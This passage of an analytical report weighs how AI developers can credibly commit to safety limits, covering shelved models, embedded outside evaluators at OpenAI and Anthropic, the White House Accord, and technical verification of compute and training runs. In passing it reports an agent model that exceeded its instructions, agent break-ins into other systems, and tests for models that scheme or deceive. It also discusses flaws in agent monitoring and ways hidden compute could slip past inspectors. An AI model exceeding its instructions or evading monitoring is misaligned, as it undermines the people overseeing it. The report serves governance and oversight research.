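OpenAI presumably lost sales by shelving the model, although it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing earlier that month. The decision is somewhat better evidence of caution than the training pauses, because some companies would have released the model with a warning and corrected it later. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and after the summer's break-ins OpenAI had particular reason to fear another. OpenAI could also still use the shelved model internally and learn from it while training the next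 one.

Anthropic had held a model back before any of these break-ins became public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Instead, it gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences before other developers had similar models. Unlike the 2022 delay, this one was public from the start. Anthropic also gave up less, because it could still work with large organisations, and it later extended the programme to about 150 more. Even a reckless developer might have chosen the same arrangement to avoid being blamed for a wave of cyberattacks.

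Mowshowitz often criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic, but he thinks they have generally made good decisions about what to release and when. None of the pauses or withheld releases of 2026 clearly tested what either company would do if a model were dangerous to the world but safe for the company's business, so a rival could agree with him and still not know.

### What a breach would have cost

The table sorts the cases by what the company gave up at the time and what it stood to lose by breaking a promise. An act without a promise can still be a sunk cost, but it doesn't tie the company's hands.

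| Case | Paid at the time | Lost by breaking the promise | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Little on most items | Some reputation | Mostly cheap talk |
| Seoul commitments | The work of writing a framework | Some reputation | Mostly cheap talk |
| Claude's delay, 2022 | Revenue and the chance to be first | No promise made | Sunk cost |
| OpenAI's charter clause | Nothing | Some reputation | Cheap talk |
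| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Nothing until it supplied the chips | Reputation and staff | Cheap talk |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Work on safeguards | Reputation, with an exception if rivals were careless | Hands loosely tied |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Days or weeks of work | No binding length promised | Sunk cost, mostly for repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Probably sales | No promise made | Sunk cost, partly for repairs |

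Anthropic's promise to pause is a unique case because the prospect of embarrassment did make the company work harder on its safeguards. But that prospect was not enough to make the company keep the promise when the next safeguards looked unattainable. Concern for reputation seems able to hold a developer to an inconvenient limit, but Anthropic's experience gives little reason to think it could do so when the limit might make the developer fall behind its competitors.

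Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Even if the state caught every violation, a single fine of that size would deter only those worth less than $1 million to the company, which is about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation. The fine also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a developer that has said only that it "may consider" pausing cannot easily violate its framework by not pausing.

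## Case report: outside evaluators inside the companies

Fines and loss of reputation deter a company from breaking a commitment only if somebody would find out. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders see more and more of their work, and they have acted on this concession more than on any promise to slow down. They began by testing each other's models.

### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI tested whether users could override higher-priority instructions given to Anthropic's models or persuade the models to break their safety rules, how often the models made things up, and whether they schemed, meaning deceived people in pursuit of a goal.

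Each company tested only models that the other had already released. A rival could have bought access and run many of the same tests without asking, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published its results. Neither company learned what the other was training. Their incentives could also have biased the results in either direction. Each had a strong reason to look for faults in its rival's models, but because each was about to publish a report on the other, each could also have gone easy in the hope of gentle treatment in return.

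Access for safety testing can also help a competitor. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial use of Claude, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's programming tools before the release of GPT-5, although its terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that it had followed normal industry practice. Anthropic kept access open for safety evaluation, but the article gives no indication that it was required to.

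### Visitors under escort

Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem because they don't sell competing models. The non-profit METR has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023, at first mostly from outside the companies and on terms that favoured them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

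A pilot earlier that year gave METR more freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could keep confidential facts out of the public report but had no right to approve it. However, they could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers couldn't distinguish a company that had never joined from one that had left after an unwelcome finding.

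METR and Redwood Research then worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test its monitoring of AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

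### Two pledges and a month of bargaining

On 12 September Amodei went much further, promising a team of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access close to an employee's. Anthropic would give them the means to check whether it was following its safety practices and commitments. They would report incidents and examine how Anthropic trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key to verifying any commitment on pace and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks.

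Anthropic could take this first step alone, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it. Amodei's second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He thought this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step was an agreement between governments.

A company can promise evaluators access without letting them freely publish what they find. Amodei said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators published.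 The companies feared that researchers who had worked inside one of them would take its secrets to another. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of the sources. Anthropic told Reuters the account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. The difference may be small in practice, because a company that decides what counts as confidential can remove a good deal from a report without claiming the right to approve it. Reuters saw a contract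 that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The evaluators also bargained in public. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Rivals had limited reason to rely on the September pledges, because nobody had yet agreed the terms.

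### The terms side by side

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives most of the terms. UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

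OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. The most detailed terms are those of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, gives the limits on talking to staff that Apollo outlined. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* mentions OpenAI's reasons for withholding information.

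| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some source code |
| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or commercial reasons |
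| Talking to staff | Encouraged | Free with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute them in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
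| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR says it takes no payment for risk assessments | Not reported |
| If access ends early | Not reported | Not reported |

The rule on staff remarks matters most when a breach is hidden. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team has switched off a safeguard. Apollo can publish this if it finds proof elsewhere or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An attentive reader would take the refusal as only a weak warning, because OpenAI might also refuse to confirm a rumour that was false or half true.

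OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest yet in reinforcement learning, and will set its own priorities. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire, whose researchers analyse the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks its task resembles contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which would mean Goodfire gave up a large sum to stay separate.

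METR's terms are also an exception within Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access and has only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as being at an early stage.

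### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Altman had promised the assessors access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that their access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff can point out what an evaluator has missed.

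Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He knew from that role how such access worked inside the company, but he also had a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two others who worked on safety.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally.

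Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a weaker promise, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's. The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, because an employee doesn't need to notify the company before a serious conversation with a colleague and can read colleagues' messages to each other. But OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and a company can describe any shortfall as a step toward meeting a pledge that has no deadline.

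### The White House Accord

The promise OpenAI preferred to cite dates from 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six companies signed it. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the one-page text, which has four layers:

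1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord is voluntary, although its text allows that governments might later make these steps law. It sets no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets up no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore hire an evaluator on terms like those of Anthropic's lowest tier, with no right to publish, and still say it had complied.

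On 3 December officials and the companies added deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" for its board committee to have met to review compliance.

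These dates make the promise easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But they cover only whether an auditor and a committee exist, not what either may see or say. Anthropic and OpenAI had already chosen evaluators when officials set the dates, so the deadline will reveal more about the other signatories. The only sanction on record for missing it is embarrassment, and Trump has called the Accord "morally binding".

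### Amodei asks for a law

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) counts the Accord as support for the first of his three steps. He proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and a general pacing of the most advanced work. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

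A legal duty to admit evaluators would greatly change their position. Anthropic can currently change METR's access, just as it can change its other policies. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares evaluators, have legal authority, and a bank can't make them leave. Even the nuclear institute INPO, a private body, can take an unresolved complaint to a regulator that can close a plant. As with any legal requirement, compliance would reveal less about a developer's intentions than a voluntary step does, but the evaluators' findings would be more dependable.

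Amodei also explains why he expects voluntary steps to spread without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible when the practice is a small burden compared with the benefit of the staff it attracts. But gaining recruits rewards the company for the practice, as gaining customers who favour careful suppliers does, so a rival can infer less from it.

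The same essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, so a competitor would have nothing to check.

### A standards body that does not yet exist

If each developer picks its own evaluator and negotiates the terms, no two assessments are comparable. A common body could make them so. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, he wanted it to be overseen by government, funded by industry and staffed by independent experts. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it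 was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

By late September the project had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes it as the companies' own substitute for the federal oversight they had first wanted. Drawing on reporting by The Information, 李 (2026) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator. That effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed new rules, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

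The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how each company should carry out its existing voluntary promises. The last two tasks would directly affect trust between rivals, because accreditation would stop a developer from hiring a friendly auditor and a shared interpretation of each promise would give everyone the same test for a breach. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

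The plan has two apparent weaknesses. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, so members would gain no new assurance about several of their competitors. The list of possible science advisers also included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, whose organisation would presumably need the authority's accreditation, though 李 notes that the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, accuses the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, a charge that raises questions of competition law. The plan was to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been confirmed by early December.

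### How independent are the evaluators?

Until such a body exists, a reader has to judge the evaluators one by one, and the obvious worry is money. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in it and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

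Evaluators' dependence on access is harder to remove. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood said that a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious accidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

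That candid admission points to a bias that no rule on payment would remove. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its tone without changing any facts. A rival should therefore give more weight to its specific findings than to its overall verdict.

METR has also published criticism of Anthropic, its host. Its *Risk Report* reviews assess whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse, and its questions too poorly framed, to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR first published that review in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it deeper access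 than any other evaluator. This is better evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism than a contract clause would be, though one case can't prove that it always will.

Outside evaluators can also check a company's redactions without revealing the redacted text. For its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full version and judged the redactions by four criteria, including how much they removed. This gave readers an outside judgment of whether the redactions were reasonable.

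### What a rival can learn

The public mainly wants to know whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work, and the new assessments address this fairly directly. A competitor wants to know too, because the answer may change its view of the race. If METR reports that a leading model conceals its misbehaviour, a developer that had thought racing was worth 5 may lower its estimate to 2, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

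A competitor that is itself holding back also wants to know whether the other company is keeping to the agreed limit. The assessments reveal much less about this. None of OpenAI's four agreements gives the assessors the task of checking a limit on speed or scale, and neither company has promised its rivals such a limit. But Amodei's description of the evaluators' role includes checking Anthropic's commitments, so METR could in principle confirm whether Anthropic delays a model when it should under its own policy.

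Even if there were a limit to check, coverage would be the main difficulty. Suppose a developer does ten large training runs a year, a breach would involve one of them, and an evaluator recognises a breach in any run it inspects. A rival initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer is keeping to the limit, then reads a clean report. The last column shows the bond that would deter a breach in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where cheating on a developer that holds back brings an extra 2.

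| Runs the evaluator inspects | Chance of catching a breach | Rival's estimate after a clean report | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen by the developer | 0% | 40% | No bond is enough |
| One, chosen at random | 10% | 43% | 20 |
| Three, chosen at random | 30% | 49% | 6.7 |
| Five, chosen at random | 50% | 57% | 4 |
| Nine, chosen at random | 90% | 87% | 2.2 |

In the stag hunt, the rival needs an estimate above 50% to go on holding back, so random checks of three runs would fall just short of persuading it. METR's first assessment at OpenAI resembles the top row, because OpenAI selected the run and METR can search only within it. This is a sensible way to study how a large model misbehaves, since the largest run probably has the most serious problems, but it can't show that OpenAI isn't doing something else elsewhere. METR's access at Anthropic is broader and may come closer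 to the lower rows, although METR might be unable to check a limit on a model's size or design because its access excludes model architecture.

Competitors also read the same redacted reports as everyone else, but they lose more from the redactions. A training run's length, start date and methods matter little to most readers but would help a competitor judge whether a developer had kept to a limit. These are also the details a developer has the strongest commercial reason to remove. Apollo's reports may appear months after the conduct they describe, but a competitor deciding whether to resume training needs an answer within days or weeks.

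Others can also learn something about a developer from its decision to admit evaluators, but what they learn depends on the terms of access. As in the earlier example of a delayed model, suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a cautious developer and 20 to a reckless one that is secretly breaking a limit. Either developer loses 3 in staff time and leaked secrets by admitting evaluators. If the evaluators find the breach, the reckless developer loses a further 30 and nobody believes it any more. With access like an employee's, they might find it 80% of the time. The reckless developer could then expect to gain 4 and lose 27, so it would keep them out. With narrow access, they might find it 20% of the time. The reckless developer could then expect to gain 16 and lose 9, so it would let them in. The cautious developer gains a net 7 with either kind of access.

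Admitting evaluators can therefore separate the two kinds of developer better than a delay does, because inspection is riskiest for developers with something to hide. But this works only if the evaluators get deep access. Every restriction OpenAI placed on its assessors makes the programme less risky for a company with something to hide, whether or not OpenAI is such a company. Now that six companies have agreed to hire auditors, a competitor learns almost nothing from the fact that a company has one, and should look at who may talk to whom and who may publish what.

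If Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to slow down as long as the other did, METR, which works inside both companies, could tell each whether the other was complying without giving details. Neither company has announced such an arrangement. A rule against serving two companies at once would prevent it if the rule applied to whole organisations, but not if it applied only to individual researchers, who could work in separate teams. Competition law might also restrict what METR could pass on.

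Such an arrangement would need a rule for what happens when access ends. The evaluator could publish a short statement on a fixed day each month, saying whether it still had the agreed access and whether the limit had held. If a developer expelled the evaluator or quietly narrowed what it could see, competitors would notice the missing statement within a month. In METR's pilot of early 2026, a company could have kept its departure secret indefinitely.

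## Technical studies of what can be checked

An evaluator can certify that a limit has held only if the limit is something an outsider can measure. A release date is the easiest thing to check, because a launch is public and checking it exposes no secrets. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that public products reveal little about what a company does in private. Their RAND working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, surveys ways for hostile states to check each other's AI work. Many of these methods would also suit companies.

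### Computing power

A developer could promise to keep every training run below a certain amount of computation. The United States for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) recall in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

Inspectors can check such a limit by counting the developer's chips, working out how much computation the chips could have done, and subtracting the uses they have verified. The limit has held if too little is left over for a forbidden run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer owns 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. Running at 40% of that speed, the chips would reach the limit in about 93 days. Over a year, the developer must therefore show what its chips were doing for about three-quarters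 of the time.

Inspectors can count a developer's AI chips without learning many of its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a register of chips, visits to check a random sample of them, and cameras to make sure that none are removed. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the time they are made. Unregistered chips are harder to find, because satellites can photograph a new data centre but probably can't tell whether it holds AI chips. Developers also rent chips, so cloud companies would have to report too. If inspectors ignored small sites, a developer could spread a large training run over many of them.

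Even an accurate count of chips leaves some doubt about how they were used. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that would need 10²⁵ operations without the repeats may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could claim that its chips were repeating calculations when they were doing something else.

### The content of a training run

A developer may also make promises about what goes into a training run, such as leaving out data on dangerous viruses. To check this, inspectors need the training records, which contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have proposed using hashes to test the records without the developer handing them over. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so the hash identifies the file, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it.

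1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the data and settings it used since the last copy.
2. It immediately gives inspectors a hash of each record but keeps the record itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some steps at random.
4. The developer loads the records for those steps into a secure computer that both sides trust. The computer checks that they match the hashes.
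5. The computer repeats each step from the saved copy and compares the result with what the developer recorded.
6. It tells the inspectors only whether each step passed.

The inspectors must choose the steps after they have the hashes. If the developer knew the choice beforehand, it could record those steps honestly and falsify the others.

Inspectors may need to repeat only a small random sample of steps to detect falsification. If the developer has falsified 1% of the steps, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors find at least one false step about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the run, and in a run of a million equal steps, repeating 300 takes only 0.03% of the original computation. Rarer falsifications take more checks to detect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026)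 calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks detect false entries in 0.1% of records with 96% probability. If a breach needs only 100 steps in a million, 300 checks will find it just 3% of the time.

An honest step may also fail its check. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and the order of the calculations, and *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing training, describes exact repetition as difficult in systems built for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts results that agree within a tolerance, which must be narrow enough to detect cheating but wide enough for honest developers to pass. If an honest step fails 0.1% of the time, an honest developer has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Under the earlier rule that inspectors must be more than twice as likely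 to catch a breach as to accuse an honest developer, the failure rate must stay below about 0.2% per step. Inspectors could accept a higher rate if they repeated a failed step on other machines before accusing anyone.

### Work that nobody recorded

Inspectors can sample only what is in the records. Suppose a developer uses 80% of its chips for a permitted run, records every step truthfully, and uses the other 20% for a forbidden run it never records. The inspectors could repeat every recorded step and find nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors must account for all the chips in known data centres and make sure there are no hidden data centres.

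Power meters do not solve the first problem, because the electricity a calculation uses varies with the numbers, their format and the chip's voltage. Suppose a developer declares 50 units of work, of a kind that can use anything from 1 to 1.5 units of energy per unit. A reading of 75 units of energy would fit an honest but inefficient run. It would also fit a developer that did the declared work efficiently, using 50 units of energy, and spent the other 25 on 50 units of hidden work that needed only half a unit of energy each.

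Kimpson and colleagues measured these differences on A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. It also combines the worst value of each factor, which a real cheat might not achieve all at once. Even so, a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The tightest restrictions they considered, which include repeating the declared work under known conditions, reduce the worst-case bound to 5.9%. If that figure held at larger scale, a developer with 100,000 chips could still hide the work of 5,900. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for months as large-scale use.

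Inspectors could also watch what enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that takes a hash of everything passing through the cables and removes places where a developer could hide messages, such as the timing of data packets. Inspectors receive only the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them. A splitter copies the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the developer can check that nothing else leaks out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. Inspectors would still have to guard against hidden transmitters and find any data centre without such a device.

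Another method limits what chips can do together, so it does not depend on records. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while a much smaller group can answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need to examine only the cables and network equipment, not the code. The limit might also prevent legitimate work with images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

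### Hardware that reports a result or enforces a limit

The secure computer that repeats training steps needs chips that neither side can spy on or manipulate. Some existing chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode for this. Both sides approve a program, the chip confirms that it is running exactly that program, and the developer's data stay encrypted outside the protected area. The program could test a model and report only that it scored below a limit. But *OVIG* cites attacks that still work against such hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the underlying data, do not rely on the chip, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large training runs.

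Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go further by putting a small security processor beside or inside each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the processor could count operations, confirm which data a run used and show that certain operations did not take place. It could also enforce limits, for example by requiring a licence that expires unless an inspector renews it, or by blocking a large run until every party to an agreement has approved it electronically. Developers would then find it much harder to break their promises, so the agreement would depend less on bonds and penalties. But a rival could withhold approval to slow a competitor, much as Williamson's supplier is tempted to seize a hostage, so it would be safer to have a neutral body approve runs.

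Both sides would have to trust the processor. In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest an open design that all parties review together, or two processors from rival suppliers whose outputs must match. They give an example in which duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, though this is not an estimate for a finished product. Factories would also need supervision. If a cheat had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, and inspectors thoroughly tested one in every 1,000 devices, chosen at random, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one compromised device. If only one device were compromised, they would probably miss it.

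Chips made before such processors existed are also a problem. Owners could add some versions of the processors to existing chips, but inspectors would first have to find those chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest registering large stocks of unprotected AI chips and probably exempting consumer graphics cards.

### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates in late 2024 of how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop:

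| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | High | Under 1 year | Unregistered chips |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Better training over slow connections |
| Accounting for chip time | Medium | Under 1 year | Repeated calculations |
| Repeating parts of a run | Medium | 1–5 years | A computer that both sides trust |
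| FlexHEG monitoring of chip activity | Medium | 2–5 years | Mass production and older chips |

Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors who can enter buildings and read code need less new technology. States might accept such inspections in an emergency, but competing developers would be reluctant to expose their code. But these estimates assume that a cheating government would spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. Most companies have fewer resources and face lawsuits if caught, so a less secure system might be enough for them.

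By mid-2026 some of these methods had reached the pilot stage. Amodo, an engineering company, describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot taps the network and repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing methods on H100 servers, with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures too. Both descriptions come from the builders, and success on one rack would not show that a method works across a data centre with 100,000 chips.

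Baker and colleagues think developers of verification technology could eventually build several independent layers of checks, but that cheats could probably evade the technical ones until research advances. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need no new technology, and they could expose a hidden data centre, which meters and network devices in known buildings would miss. But their success depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are.

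### Internal use of a model

A developer could promise not to use a new model inside the company until it has passed certain tests. Customers would never see a breach, and a breach might not require a training run. Internal use already affects the speed of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures are the company's own estimates.

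Inspectors could check which model is running by keeping hashes of its inputs and outputs, then rerunning a random sample on the approved model. If the outputs differed by more than allowed, the developer might be using another model. Amodo lists this among the claims that verification might cover. But the method checks only recorded use, and a few researchers using a secret model might need so few chips that their work would fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues do not promise to detect use on that scale.

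A ban on using AI to design its successor would be harder still to check, because staff may use the same approved model to fix a billing program and to improve a training method. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to read what staff asked the model to do, which would expose the research. Taps on the data centre's cables would help little, because a useful research idea may fit on a page and so be much harder to detect than the large file of a new model. Interviews with staff are probably more useful, provided that evaluators can talk to them freely.

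### Progress in algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model without exceeding a limit on computation. If the computation needed for a given result halves every year, then after two years a run at the limit will achieve what once took four times as much computation. Developers could lower the limit each year, but they would need to know how fast each other's methods were improving. Inspectors can't prove that a company hasn't thought of a better method, and the company may be able to test one in small experiments.

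A limit could instead apply to how good the resulting model is. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score is better. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

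OpenAI published scores for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI systems.

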